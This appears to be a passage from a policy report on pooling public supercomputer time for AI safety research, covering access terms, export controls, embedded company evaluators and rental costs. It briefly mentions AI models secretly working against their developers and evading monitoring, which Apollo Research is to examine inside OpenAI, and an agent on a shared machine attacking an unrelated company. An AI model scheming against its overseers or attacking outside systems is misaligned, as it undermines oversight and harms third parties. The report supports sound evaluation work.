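Those terms also leave the research team's employer with most of the risk. Users are responsible for everything that happens under their accounts, mustn't try to breach the machine's security, and must cover Bristol's costs if their use leads to a claim by a third party. The terms don't mention AI agents. Read literally, they would make a ten-person institute liable if its agent attacked an unrelated company. A pool should agree in advance which tests are allowed and who insures them.

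Tests of hacking skills are the least suitable for a shared machine. An ordinary research task with a few approved tools carries much less risk, and a fixed list of questions needs no outside connection.

### Who may log in?

Isambard-AI's terms don't forbid access from abroad. They require users to take particular care with export law when logging in from outside the UK, and to exchange data only with locations that the university or UKRI has approved. This partly answers the question that UKRI's notices left open for the team from Toronto, London and Tokyo, but the project must still meet the rule about taking place in the UK.

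Every user also needs an employer that will take responsibility for them. BriCS accepts only professional or institutional email addresses, as a sign that the institution accepts liability for the person. A project leader can create accounts only for employees of organisations named on the grant, so the Toronto institute should make sure the application names it.

US export controls apply even to the chips in a British machine. Since 2022, the US has required a licence to send H100-class chips to China, including chips that another country has already bought, so Bristol couldn't ship its superchips to Beijing without American permission. The position on remote use is less clear, because the US Commerce Department has generally treated computing time as a service, not an export of the chip.

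In May 2025, however, the department warned that providers may need a licence if they know that a Chinese-headquartered customer will train AI models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department control remote use more broadly, but the bill still needed to pass the Senate. That month the department also began to consider, case by case, sales to China of chips as powerful as the H200. Because the rules are changing so quickly, a pool would need new legal advice before each round of awards.

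Britain and the EU also have their own checks. Citizens of many countries, including China but not the EU countries, the US, Canada or Japan, need clearance under the UK's Academic Technology Approval Scheme before they come to do research in certain sensitive subjects. UK export law can also apply to controlled technology sent electronically, with stricter rules when the technology may have a military end use in China. A non-binding EU recommendation from 2024 asks governments and universities to assess the security risks of research partnerships without singling out any country. Research partnerships must also comply with EU export law, which is binding.

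Individual centres can be stricter. CSC's *Export restrictions and sanctions* (2025) bars users of the Finnish centre that hosts LUMI from being affiliated with organisations operating in countries subject to sanctions, and from transferring software, results or "competences" to countries under export restrictions. That wording is very broad. The EU has sanctioned individual Chinese companies and keeps an arms embargo on China, but it has no general ban on trade with the country. A Chinese applicant, or a European one with a second post in Shanghai, would have to ask CSC how the rules apply to them.

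### A Chinese participant

Suppose the team from three countries wants to add a Chinese researcher. The person's employer and location matter as much as their nationality:

- **A Chinese citizen employed by the London university** has the best chance. They may need clearance for their visa, and Bristol's terms warn that special regulations control use by nationals of "certain countries", which they don't name. If the checks go well, the person can work much like any other colleague.
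- **A researcher at a civilian university in Beijing** would need that university to be on the grant, approval of the location, and an assessment of possible military uses. Nothing in Bristol's terms rules this out automatically, but a cautious official could easily refuse.
- **A researcher at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence** would be the hardest to admit. The academy has taken part in international discussions of AI safety, but in March 2025 the US put it on its Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to it. A centre full of American chips is unlikely to accept the legal risk.

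Excluding all three would weaken an international safety effort, since China has many of the world's AI researchers and several leading developers. But a centre that let them all log in could lose its good standing with the American government, which influences whether the centre can buy its next machine.

It would be better for research teams to share experiments without sharing access to a machine. A team in Beijing and a team in Bristol could download the same open-weight model, run the same published test on their own countries' machines, and compare the results. If either team doubted the other's results, it could repeat a random 5% of the runs. US export rules generally don't cover information that is already public. This approach would work for tests of deception or flattery, but not for research on weapons, because neither government would want the details published.

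### Three ways to study a model

A company has no obligation to share a closed model's parameters even when a government provides the chips, and few public machines could protect those parameters. Outside researchers therefore have three main arrangements to choose from.

| | Open-weight model on a public machine | Closed model through the company's service | Outside evaluators inside the company |
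|---|---|---|---|
| What researchers can examine | Parameters and internals, and sometimes training data | Answers, and sometimes limited fine-tuning | Unreleased versions, training data, code and staff, as agreed |
| Public computing needed | A lot for training, less for tests | Very little | Little, if the company supplies it |
| Who can restrict the work | The computing centre | The company | The company, within the contract |
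| Who can repeat it | Anyone with enough chips | Anyone, while the service is available | Hardly anyone |

A shared computing pool can support work on open-weight models without high-security storage for the weights. RAND notes that once a model is public, securing particular copies of it has no value. But results from studying an open-weight model apply directly only to that model, and the best closed models may behave differently.

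Researchers who test a model through a company's service can study the product that people use, but the company sees their queries and can change or withdraw the model. Security measures can also interfere with testing. RAND's SL3 measures include limiting the number of queries per user and blocking suspicious ones, because thieves can use a model's answers to train a copy. Safety tests often involve thousands of queries that look suspicious, so researchers need an agreement with the company before they start, or they may lose their account halfway through.

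Only the third arrangement lets outsiders see how a closed model developed its behavior. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside his company with the same kind of access as employees. OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same promise that day.

### What became of the September promises?

Both companies have started, but on narrower terms than those promises suggested. Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, and will pay for the work itself. Tom's Guide notes that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators has opposed such commercial ties in an open letter.

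Publication quickly became the main dispute. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, citing two unnamed people, says Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control on 5 October over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. Faculty may be one of the new evaluators. OpenAI said it wants to remove confidential information, not approve the whole text.

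The companies' worry about secrets is reasonable. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give away a valuable technique. But one proposed safeguard, banning evaluators from working at two companies at once, would make it harder to compare companies' models.

OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputes this, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whoever is right, evaluators learn less if employees are afraid to talk to them.

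On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months to check whether training rewarded models for secretly working against their developers, and whether OpenAI's monitoring would catch a model that did. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

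In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised. That seems right, since OpenAI grants access according to what each evaluation needs. The evaluators can still see unreleased models and the training that produced them, which is far more than a public supercomputer could offer.

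Better access doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to conclude much from test results about situations outside the test.

Evaluators could use public machines to build a test on open-weight models, plant known faults in some of them, and measure how often the test finds the faults. They could then take the finished test to a company and run it on a closed model there, using the company's chips. The public centre would never hold the closed model, and the evaluators would know their test's error rate before a four-month visit began.

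## How would a shared international pool work, and would buying capacity be better?

Buying computing time would be simpler than pooling it for a programme that only needs chips. If Isambard-AI, JUPITER and ABCI 3.0 each gave 5% of their time, they would supply about 15 million GPU-hours a year, which a funder could probably rent for tens of millions of dollars. A pool makes more sense as a way to commit governments and their computing engineers to safety research for several years. No group of governments runs a pool for safety research, but seven European countries have just announced plans for a much larger one for general AI research.

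### Plans that exist on paper

Many proposals for joint AI research are named after CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that its member countries fund together. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) traces "CERN for AI" to the scientist Gary Marcus, who suggested it at a summit in 2017. Supporters still disagree about whether it should train frontier models, develop socially useful applications, or do basic research, including research on safety.

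The International Center for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* describes a European institution whose core mission would be to make AI trustworthy. It would have one hub for staff and up to five for computing, and would be open to like-minded countries outside the EU. The plan budgets €30–35 billion over three years for competitive computing.

Another paper, the International Center for Future Generations' *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, suggests buying about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips to compete with the leading companies by 2026. Each GB200 has two GPUs, so the purchase would provide roughly the computing power of 900,000 H100s, and Colossus 2 is already about 60% larger than that.

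Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, proposed a European AI Research Council in July 2024 to "pool all of our resources", according to the International Center for Future Generations' *Why EU’s AI development needs a CERN moment*. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) goes further and argues that a partnership of "AI bridge powers" could produce frontier models. It estimates that the US controls about 75% of the world's AI computing. The partners would have to build most of the capacity they need, because existing public machines are far smaller than Colossus 2.

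Two proposals are closer to a pool for safety research. Duncan Cass-Beggs, Matthew da Mota and Abhiram Reddy, of the Canadian think tank CIGI, have outlined a joint international laboratory for AI safety and security, according to the trade site PYMNTS. *Compute for Good* proposes a more modest approach, using machines that Europe already has. It recommends lowering the minimum request on EuroHPC machines so that more researchers can work on trustworthy AI, and creating a computing fund that the EU's AI Office could spend on evaluating frontier systems. The AI factories would then serve as a trial for a future CERN for AI.

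Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, thinks the main obstacle is the lack of a detailed plan. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he says the idea has a low "policy readiness level" because nobody has shown how it would fit the incentives of companies and governments. A small pool is easier to plan in detail than a new laboratory, which is a good reason to start with the pool.

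*A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI safety needs enforcement more than research, so a centre without legal powers wouldn't change what companies do. That is a fair criticism of proposing a research centre as a substitute for regulation. But regulators also need tests that work, and a pool could help researchers develop them.

### The network of safety institutes

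The governments that own the three machines already belong to the same network, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The UK coordinates the network, whose ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US.

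The announcement describes a body that exchanges knowledge about testing but has no computers to share. The body's founding statement, ISED's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, listed research and testing among its priorities. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the members met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance on good practice.

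The network could therefore define which tests and experiments matter most, but another organisation would have to hold and distribute the computing time. A pool that rewarded only donors of machine time would also exclude network members such as Kenya and Singapore, which have none of the large machines described earlier.

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway called on governments to explore something broader, a new institution within the UN system that could set standards for frontier AI and verify compliance. They also called for trusted evaluation skills in every region. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that 22 political leaders endorsed the call, not including those of the US, China, Britain or France. The call doesn't create an agency, and governments would have to negotiate any details.

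### Seven countries study a pool

The closest real case is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched in Paris on 2 December 2026. Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) describes it as combining public computing capacity with private investment. The seven governments are considering contributing 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running continuously.

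EFAI's non-profit laboratory plans to work on models of the physical world, new training methods, simulation and tools for science. It isn't a safety project, but its structure would suit a safety pool. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* reports that the governments are preparing a public consortium to gather the computing time. The consortium will own the laboratory, which will hire the researchers, choose the projects and divide the time among them. An advisory committee will help write the rules for allocating the public resources.

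The governments haven't said how many hours each country will give or which machines will supply them. If all the time came from Leonardo's older chips, 100 million GPU-hours would equal only about 32 million on an H100.

By stated value, companies are contributing more than governments. Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży* says AMD and Schwarz Digits, the computing arm of a German retail group, have promised over €800 million in money, computing and engineering help over five years. The French presidency values the whole first phase at more than €1 billion. If most of the remaining €200 million or so is for public computing, governments are valuing their 500 million GPU-hours at around €0.40 each. The announcements don't explain how the total was calculated, so this is only a hint that governments put a low price on their own machines.

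EFAI's organisers expect to start work and announce more contributors in the second quarter of 2027. By then it should be clearer whether seven governments can turn the promised hours into usable computing time.

### Five per cent of three machines

A pool for safety research could start much smaller, with 5% of the time on one British, one German and one Japanese machine:

| Machine | Chips | 5% of a year (GPU-hours) | Equivalent chips running all year |
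|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 2.4 million | 272 |
| JUPITER | 23,536 | 10.3 million | 1,177 |
| ABCI 3.0 | 6,128 | 2.7 million | 306 |
| Total | 35,112 | 15.4 million | 1,756 |

With JUPITER's chips rounded up to 24,000, the total is 15.6 million GPU-hours, or about 1,800 chips. Both figures are maximums, reached only if every chip works every hour of the year. If maintenance, faults and gaps between jobs take up 15% of the time, about 13.1 million GPU-hours remain. The 15% is an assumption, and a new machine could easily lose more time than that in its first year.

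This is tiny by frontier standards. Colossus 2 could supply the same amount of computing time in about nine hours. At 40% utilisation, a year of the pool's time would provide 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly less than the estimated compute used to train GPT-4.

The pool is large compared with the experiments that safety researchers publish. Even if every team needs twice the hours it calculates, the pool could support 37 studies a year the size of the study with 72 poisoned models. It could instead train about 440 models of 7 billion parameters.

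JUPITER would supply two-thirds of the hours. Jülich and EuroHPC own it jointly, so either could make the pledge from its own share. But if they hold equal shares, pledging 5% of the machine would take 10% of that owner's share, which is much more to ask.

### What would the same hours cost to rent?

Rental prices depend on the provider, the length of the contract and how many chips the customer wants connected together. The next table assumes three round prices for an H100-class chip, excluding storage and support.

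| Price per GPU-hour | Pool's 13.1 million hours, per year | Over five years | Hours that $50 million a year would buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $26 million | $131 million | 25 million |
| $3 | $39 million | $197 million | 16.7 million |
| $4 | $52 million | $262 million | 12.5 million |

At $3 an hour, Britain's contribution would be worth about $6 million a year, Japan's about $7 million and JUPITER's about $26 million. These are small sums for a government. The UK government plans to invest up to £2 billion in public computing over the coming years.

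The owners would pay almost none of this in cash, because they have already bought the machines. But Isambard-AI is full, so each hour that a foreign safety team uses is an hour that a British chemist or start-up doesn't get. The rental price roughly measures that loss.

### Dividing the time

The owners could set aside a fixed share of each machine or consider projects one at a time. Considering projects individually would let each government refuse any it disliked, but safety teams would again have to enter the competitions that made access so difficult for the group from Toronto, London and Tokyo. A fixed share for three years or more would let teams plan a series of experiments.

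It would be better to provide that share as a yearly budget of GPU-hours than as a permanent block of chips, because the pool could then use more chips at some times and fewer at others. On Isambard-AI, a permanent 5% would be 68 nodes, and the three-country team's 300,000 GPU-hours would take 46 days on all of them. With 1,000 chips at once, the team would finish in 12 or 13 days. The centre could schedule the work around its other users, provided it guaranteed a start date.

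One panel should judge the science for all three machines, as PRACE's panel did for its machines. Safety research is a small field, and many people in it have worked together or for the same companies, so panel members would have to declare their interests and leave the room when a friend's or rival's proposal was discussed. Each centre's engineers would check the software separately. For small requests, up to perhaps 20,000 GPU-hours, an official and one specialist could decide within a week.

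Guaranteed return is harder to settle. Contributors will want something for their own researchers, but if they all get back exactly what they gave, the pool has only helped them swap machines. One compromise is to guarantee half and award the rest on merit:

| Portion | Usable GPU-hours a year |
|---|---|
| Guaranteed to teams from EuroHPC's countries | 4.4 million |
| Guaranteed to teams in Japan | 1.1 million |
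| Guaranteed to teams in the UK | 1.0 million |
| Open to every country in the pool | 6.5 million |

Governments care where their money is spent. Canada is contributing up to $1 million to an international fund for alignment research, but CIFAR, the Canadian research organisation that handles the money, says the contribution is specifically for Canadian work. France has promised €100 million for computing time from the EU's AI gigafactories, but only from a site in France, according to LeMagIT's *Infrastructure d’IA : l’UE lance son projet AI Gigafactories*.

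Countries without a suitable machine could pay in cash. If Canada gave $5 million and the pool rented GPUs at $3 an hour each, that would add 1.7 million GPU-hours, or 70% as many as a 5% share of Isambard-AI provides. The Toronto institute could then lead an application itself instead of finding a professor in Zurich to lead it.

Researchers should need to fill in only one application. They would state the chips, storage and dates they need, and the pool's staff would choose the machine. This would prevent the split awards that push teams into training one model across several sites. Local checks on users would remain, but the staff could start them during the scientific review so that they don't add months at the end.

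### Engineers and emergencies

Ten engineers might cost $2 million a year at $200,000 each, about 5% of the pool's value at the $3 rate. They would probably be the pool's best use of money. Poor settings can easily double the GPU-hours a visiting team uses, so engineers who prevented this in even a tenth of the work would cover their cost.

The three machines are similar enough for shared support to be practical. The engineers could maintain one set of tested containers for Isambard-AI and JUPITER, which use the same superchip, and an x86 version for ABCI. They could also keep copies of large open-weight models on each machine. Researchers then wouldn't all have to spend their first week downloading the same models and fixing the same software.

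Urgent work needs its own rule. Suppose a company releases an open-weight model and researchers suspect it has a dangerous skill. Running a billion test tokens on Llama 3 405B, as in the earlier example, would take only eight and a half hours on 272 chips, far less time than a month-long review.

The pool could reserve 10% of its computing time, about 1.3 million GPU-hours a year, for urgent tests, which a duty officer could approve within a day. Between urgent tests, other teams could use the reserved chips for work that can stop at short notice. The rules should define an emergency narrowly so that researchers can't use the reserve to meet conference deadlines.

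### Renting or building instead

The alternatives differ most in control and speed. The costs below are for 13.1 million usable GPU-hours a year, and the times are estimates based on the cases in earlier sections.

| Option | Cost per year | Time to first experiments | Independence | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool of public time | About $2 million for staff; other researchers lose time | A year or more to agree, then weeks | Depends on several governments | Low: queues and local rules |
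| Rented cloud | $26 million to $52 million | Weeks | Depends on a cloud company and yearly budgets | High: servers can stay on |
| Dedicated cluster | About $28 million, averaged over five years | About two years | Depends on its funders | Highest |
| Company gift | Little | Months, once the terms are settled | Depends on the donor | Set by the donor |

Rented cloud capacity suits work that public machines handle badly. Researchers can run agents for weeks without resubmitting jobs, and a team that finishes early can stop paying. But a safety institute that rented from Amazon or Microsoft would depend on a company with a stake in the models it studies, since Amazon's largest site in the earlier comparison mainly serves Anthropic and Microsoft's serves OpenAI. The institute would need at least two suppliers to reduce that risk.

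The estimate for a dedicated cluster starts with 1,756 GH200 chips at £25,000 each, the University of Bristol's figure, or about $59 million. Electricity adds $10 million over five years, at JUPITER's power use per chip and an assumed price of $0.20 per kilowatt-hour. Doubling the total to cover storage, the building and staff gives $138 million, or about $2.10 per usable GPU-hour.

That is cheap only if the chips stay busy. At half the use, each hour costs $4.20, more than the highest rental price in the table. Because safety teams' demand is uneven, a single institute runs a real risk of leaving chips idle, but the risk is much lower for a cluster that dozens of teams share.

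Building also takes time. EuroHPC opened the tender for LUMI-AI, LUMI's successor in Finland, in May 2025 and signed a €387.8 million contract with AMD as the chip supplier on 31 August 2026. It expects to install the machine in the second half of 2027. Hart (2026), in *AMD Wins €387.8M Europe AI Supercomputer Deal*, reports that LUMI-AI will have ten times LUMI's AI capacity. If that multiple refers to 16-bit speed, LUMI-AI will cost about €8,500 per H100-equivalent, a third or less of the Bristol price. Large orders of newer chips evidently get much more computing for the money. This is an argument for adding the share meant for safety research to a big national purchase instead of building a small machine.

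### Nvidia's $250 million

The largest gift of computing for safety research so far is a pledge that NVIDIA announced on 14 October 2026. The donation, "valued at $250 million", would provide $50 million of computing access a year over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

Most of this will go to the wider British research community. A smaller part will support three named groups:

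- the British Open-Ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD), which Oxford leads and which studies how AI systems can learn and adapt alongside people
- the Science of Fundamental AI Research Lab (SOFAIR), which University College London leads and which works on new open-source designs for AI
- Imperial College London, for safety engineering and robotics

NVIDIA will pay for researchers to use computers in the UK through British cloud companies in its partner programme. It won't give the researchers chips or money. The research will cover secure agents, the security of open models, and ways to reduce real threats. It will include work with two NVIDIA products, the OpenShell software for running agents and a reference design called Sentry.

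The announcement leaves the choice of cloud companies, the technical design and the commercial terms "to be agreed", and Dina (2026) stresses in *Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research* that nothing is settled yet. The number of GPU-hours is also unknown. At $3 an hour, $50 million buys more GPU-hours than the whole 5% pool would supply in a year, but above about $3.80 an hour it buys fewer. If NVIDIA values the donation at its partners' list prices, the donation could provide considerably fewer hours than a large customer would get for the same money.

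The gift also has a commercial purpose. NVIDIA will pay companies that buy its chips, and British researchers will build their tools on its hardware and some of its software. The computing is still just as useful to the researchers, and cloud time could support agent research, which a pool of batch queues would not serve well.

Nvidia's $250 million pledge can't replace an international pool, because it is for British research. Channel NewsAsia's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* describes it as support for the UK's ambition to become a centre for AI governance and security. The London members of the three-country team might benefit, but nothing in the announcement helps the Toronto institute apply.

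### The Alignment Project already crosses borders

The UK-led Alignment Project is a better model for international access. It funds research on keeping AI systems aligned with human interests and under human control. When it launched in 2025, the UK government offered grants of up to £1 million per project, Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud credits worth up to £5 million in total, and introductions to private investors. It invited other governments, philanthropists and companies to contribute money or computing.

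At $3 an hour, the full £5 million of credits would buy about 2.2 million GPU-hours, nearly as much as 5% of Isambard-AI provides in a year. AWS may charge more for well-connected chips. The credits are also a total for the fund, not a yearly supply.

Teams at universities, companies and non-profits anywhere in the world can apply, subject to checks. The AI Security Institute offers each successful team a package suited to its needs, which can combine cash, computing credits and help from expert researchers. This way, a team doesn't get money for salaries from one funder and then fail to get chips from another. The first grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million.

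OpenAI later gave £5.6 million, bringing the project's total resources to over £27 million, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*. The first round supported 60 projects in eight countries.

This is strong evidence that an international safety programme doesn't need a computing treaty. Governments and companies put money into one fund, one institute runs the selection, and researchers abroad get cloud time. A pool could begin as an addition to this fund. Bristol, Jülich and AIST would pledge hours on their public machines, and the AI Security Institute's staff would offer each team either those hours or cloud credits, depending on which suited its experiment. Jülich and AIST might object to a British institute distributing their time, but they could sit on the panel.

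### If it is so cheap, why not just buy it?

The strongest argument for buying capacity is that the pool's hours cost less than many ordinary government programmes. Negotiators from three jurisdictions could spend two years arranging capacity that a funder could rent in a month, and the lawyers and officials would add to the cost.

Supporters of pooling can reply that sharing chips matters less than sharing expertise. Every centre that joined would have to solve problems of access, security and support for safety teams, and its engineers would learn how those teams work. The fixes found on Alps for slow networks and faulty drivers are more useful when other centres adopt them, and a cloud contract would not spread that knowledge among public institutions. *Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up* argues that AI safety lacks the common infrastructure of large scientific projects. CESAER's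 *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026) reports a similar argument from the computer scientists Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, who think Europe needs talent, infrastructure and long-term public commitment in one centre, not just computers spread across the continent.

Their argument also counts against a pool in which the centres provide only access to their machines. Such a pool would produce neither commitment nor expertise, and the contributors would do better to send money. A pool with shared engineers, a standing panel and a common library of tests would have some of a laboratory's advantages at a small fraction of its cost.

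National researchers have a more personal reason to object, because they would lose computing time. A 5% share of Isambard-AI is 2.4 million GPU-hours, almost a third of the budget for the 2026 Open Access call. The contributing governments can reduce this loss by taking the pool's hours from new capacity instead of existing awards. Guaranteed return would also give some of the time back, but to safety researchers rather than to those in other fields, such as chemistry, who lost it. Some researchers would still be worse off, and governments that join should acknowledge this.

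Chips age quickly, so 5% of today's machines would shrink relative to frontier computing capacity. A cash budget avoids this because the buyer can rent newer chips every year. Governments could get a similar effect by pledging a percentage of their national AI computing capacity, whichever machines they have at the time. If the UK reaches its target for 2030 and that target means about 106,000 H100-equivalents, 5% would be 5,300 chips instead of 272. But ministers may hesitate to promise a share of machines they haven't bought yet.

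A contributor might also leave within a few weeks because of a change of government or a dispute over export rules. Losing JUPITER would cut the pool from 15.4 million GPU-hours to 5.1 million. A one-year notice period and a promise to finish running projects would protect most teams. Full protection would require a reserve of about $26 million to replace a year of JUPITER's hours with rented ones at $3 each. Cash programmes face the same risk, since a parliament can cut a grant just as easily.

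Gifts from AI companies raise doubts about influence. OpenAI says its money won't affect which projects the Alignment Project chooses, and the AI Security Institute oversees the selection. This is a good safeguard against a donor picking friendly researchers, but it does less to stop a donor from deciding the subject in advance, as NVIDIA has by limiting its gift to agents and related security work. Researchers who want to ask whether companies should build such agents at all will have to find computing elsewhere, and public machines are one of the few sources where no chip maker or AI developer has a say in what researchers study.
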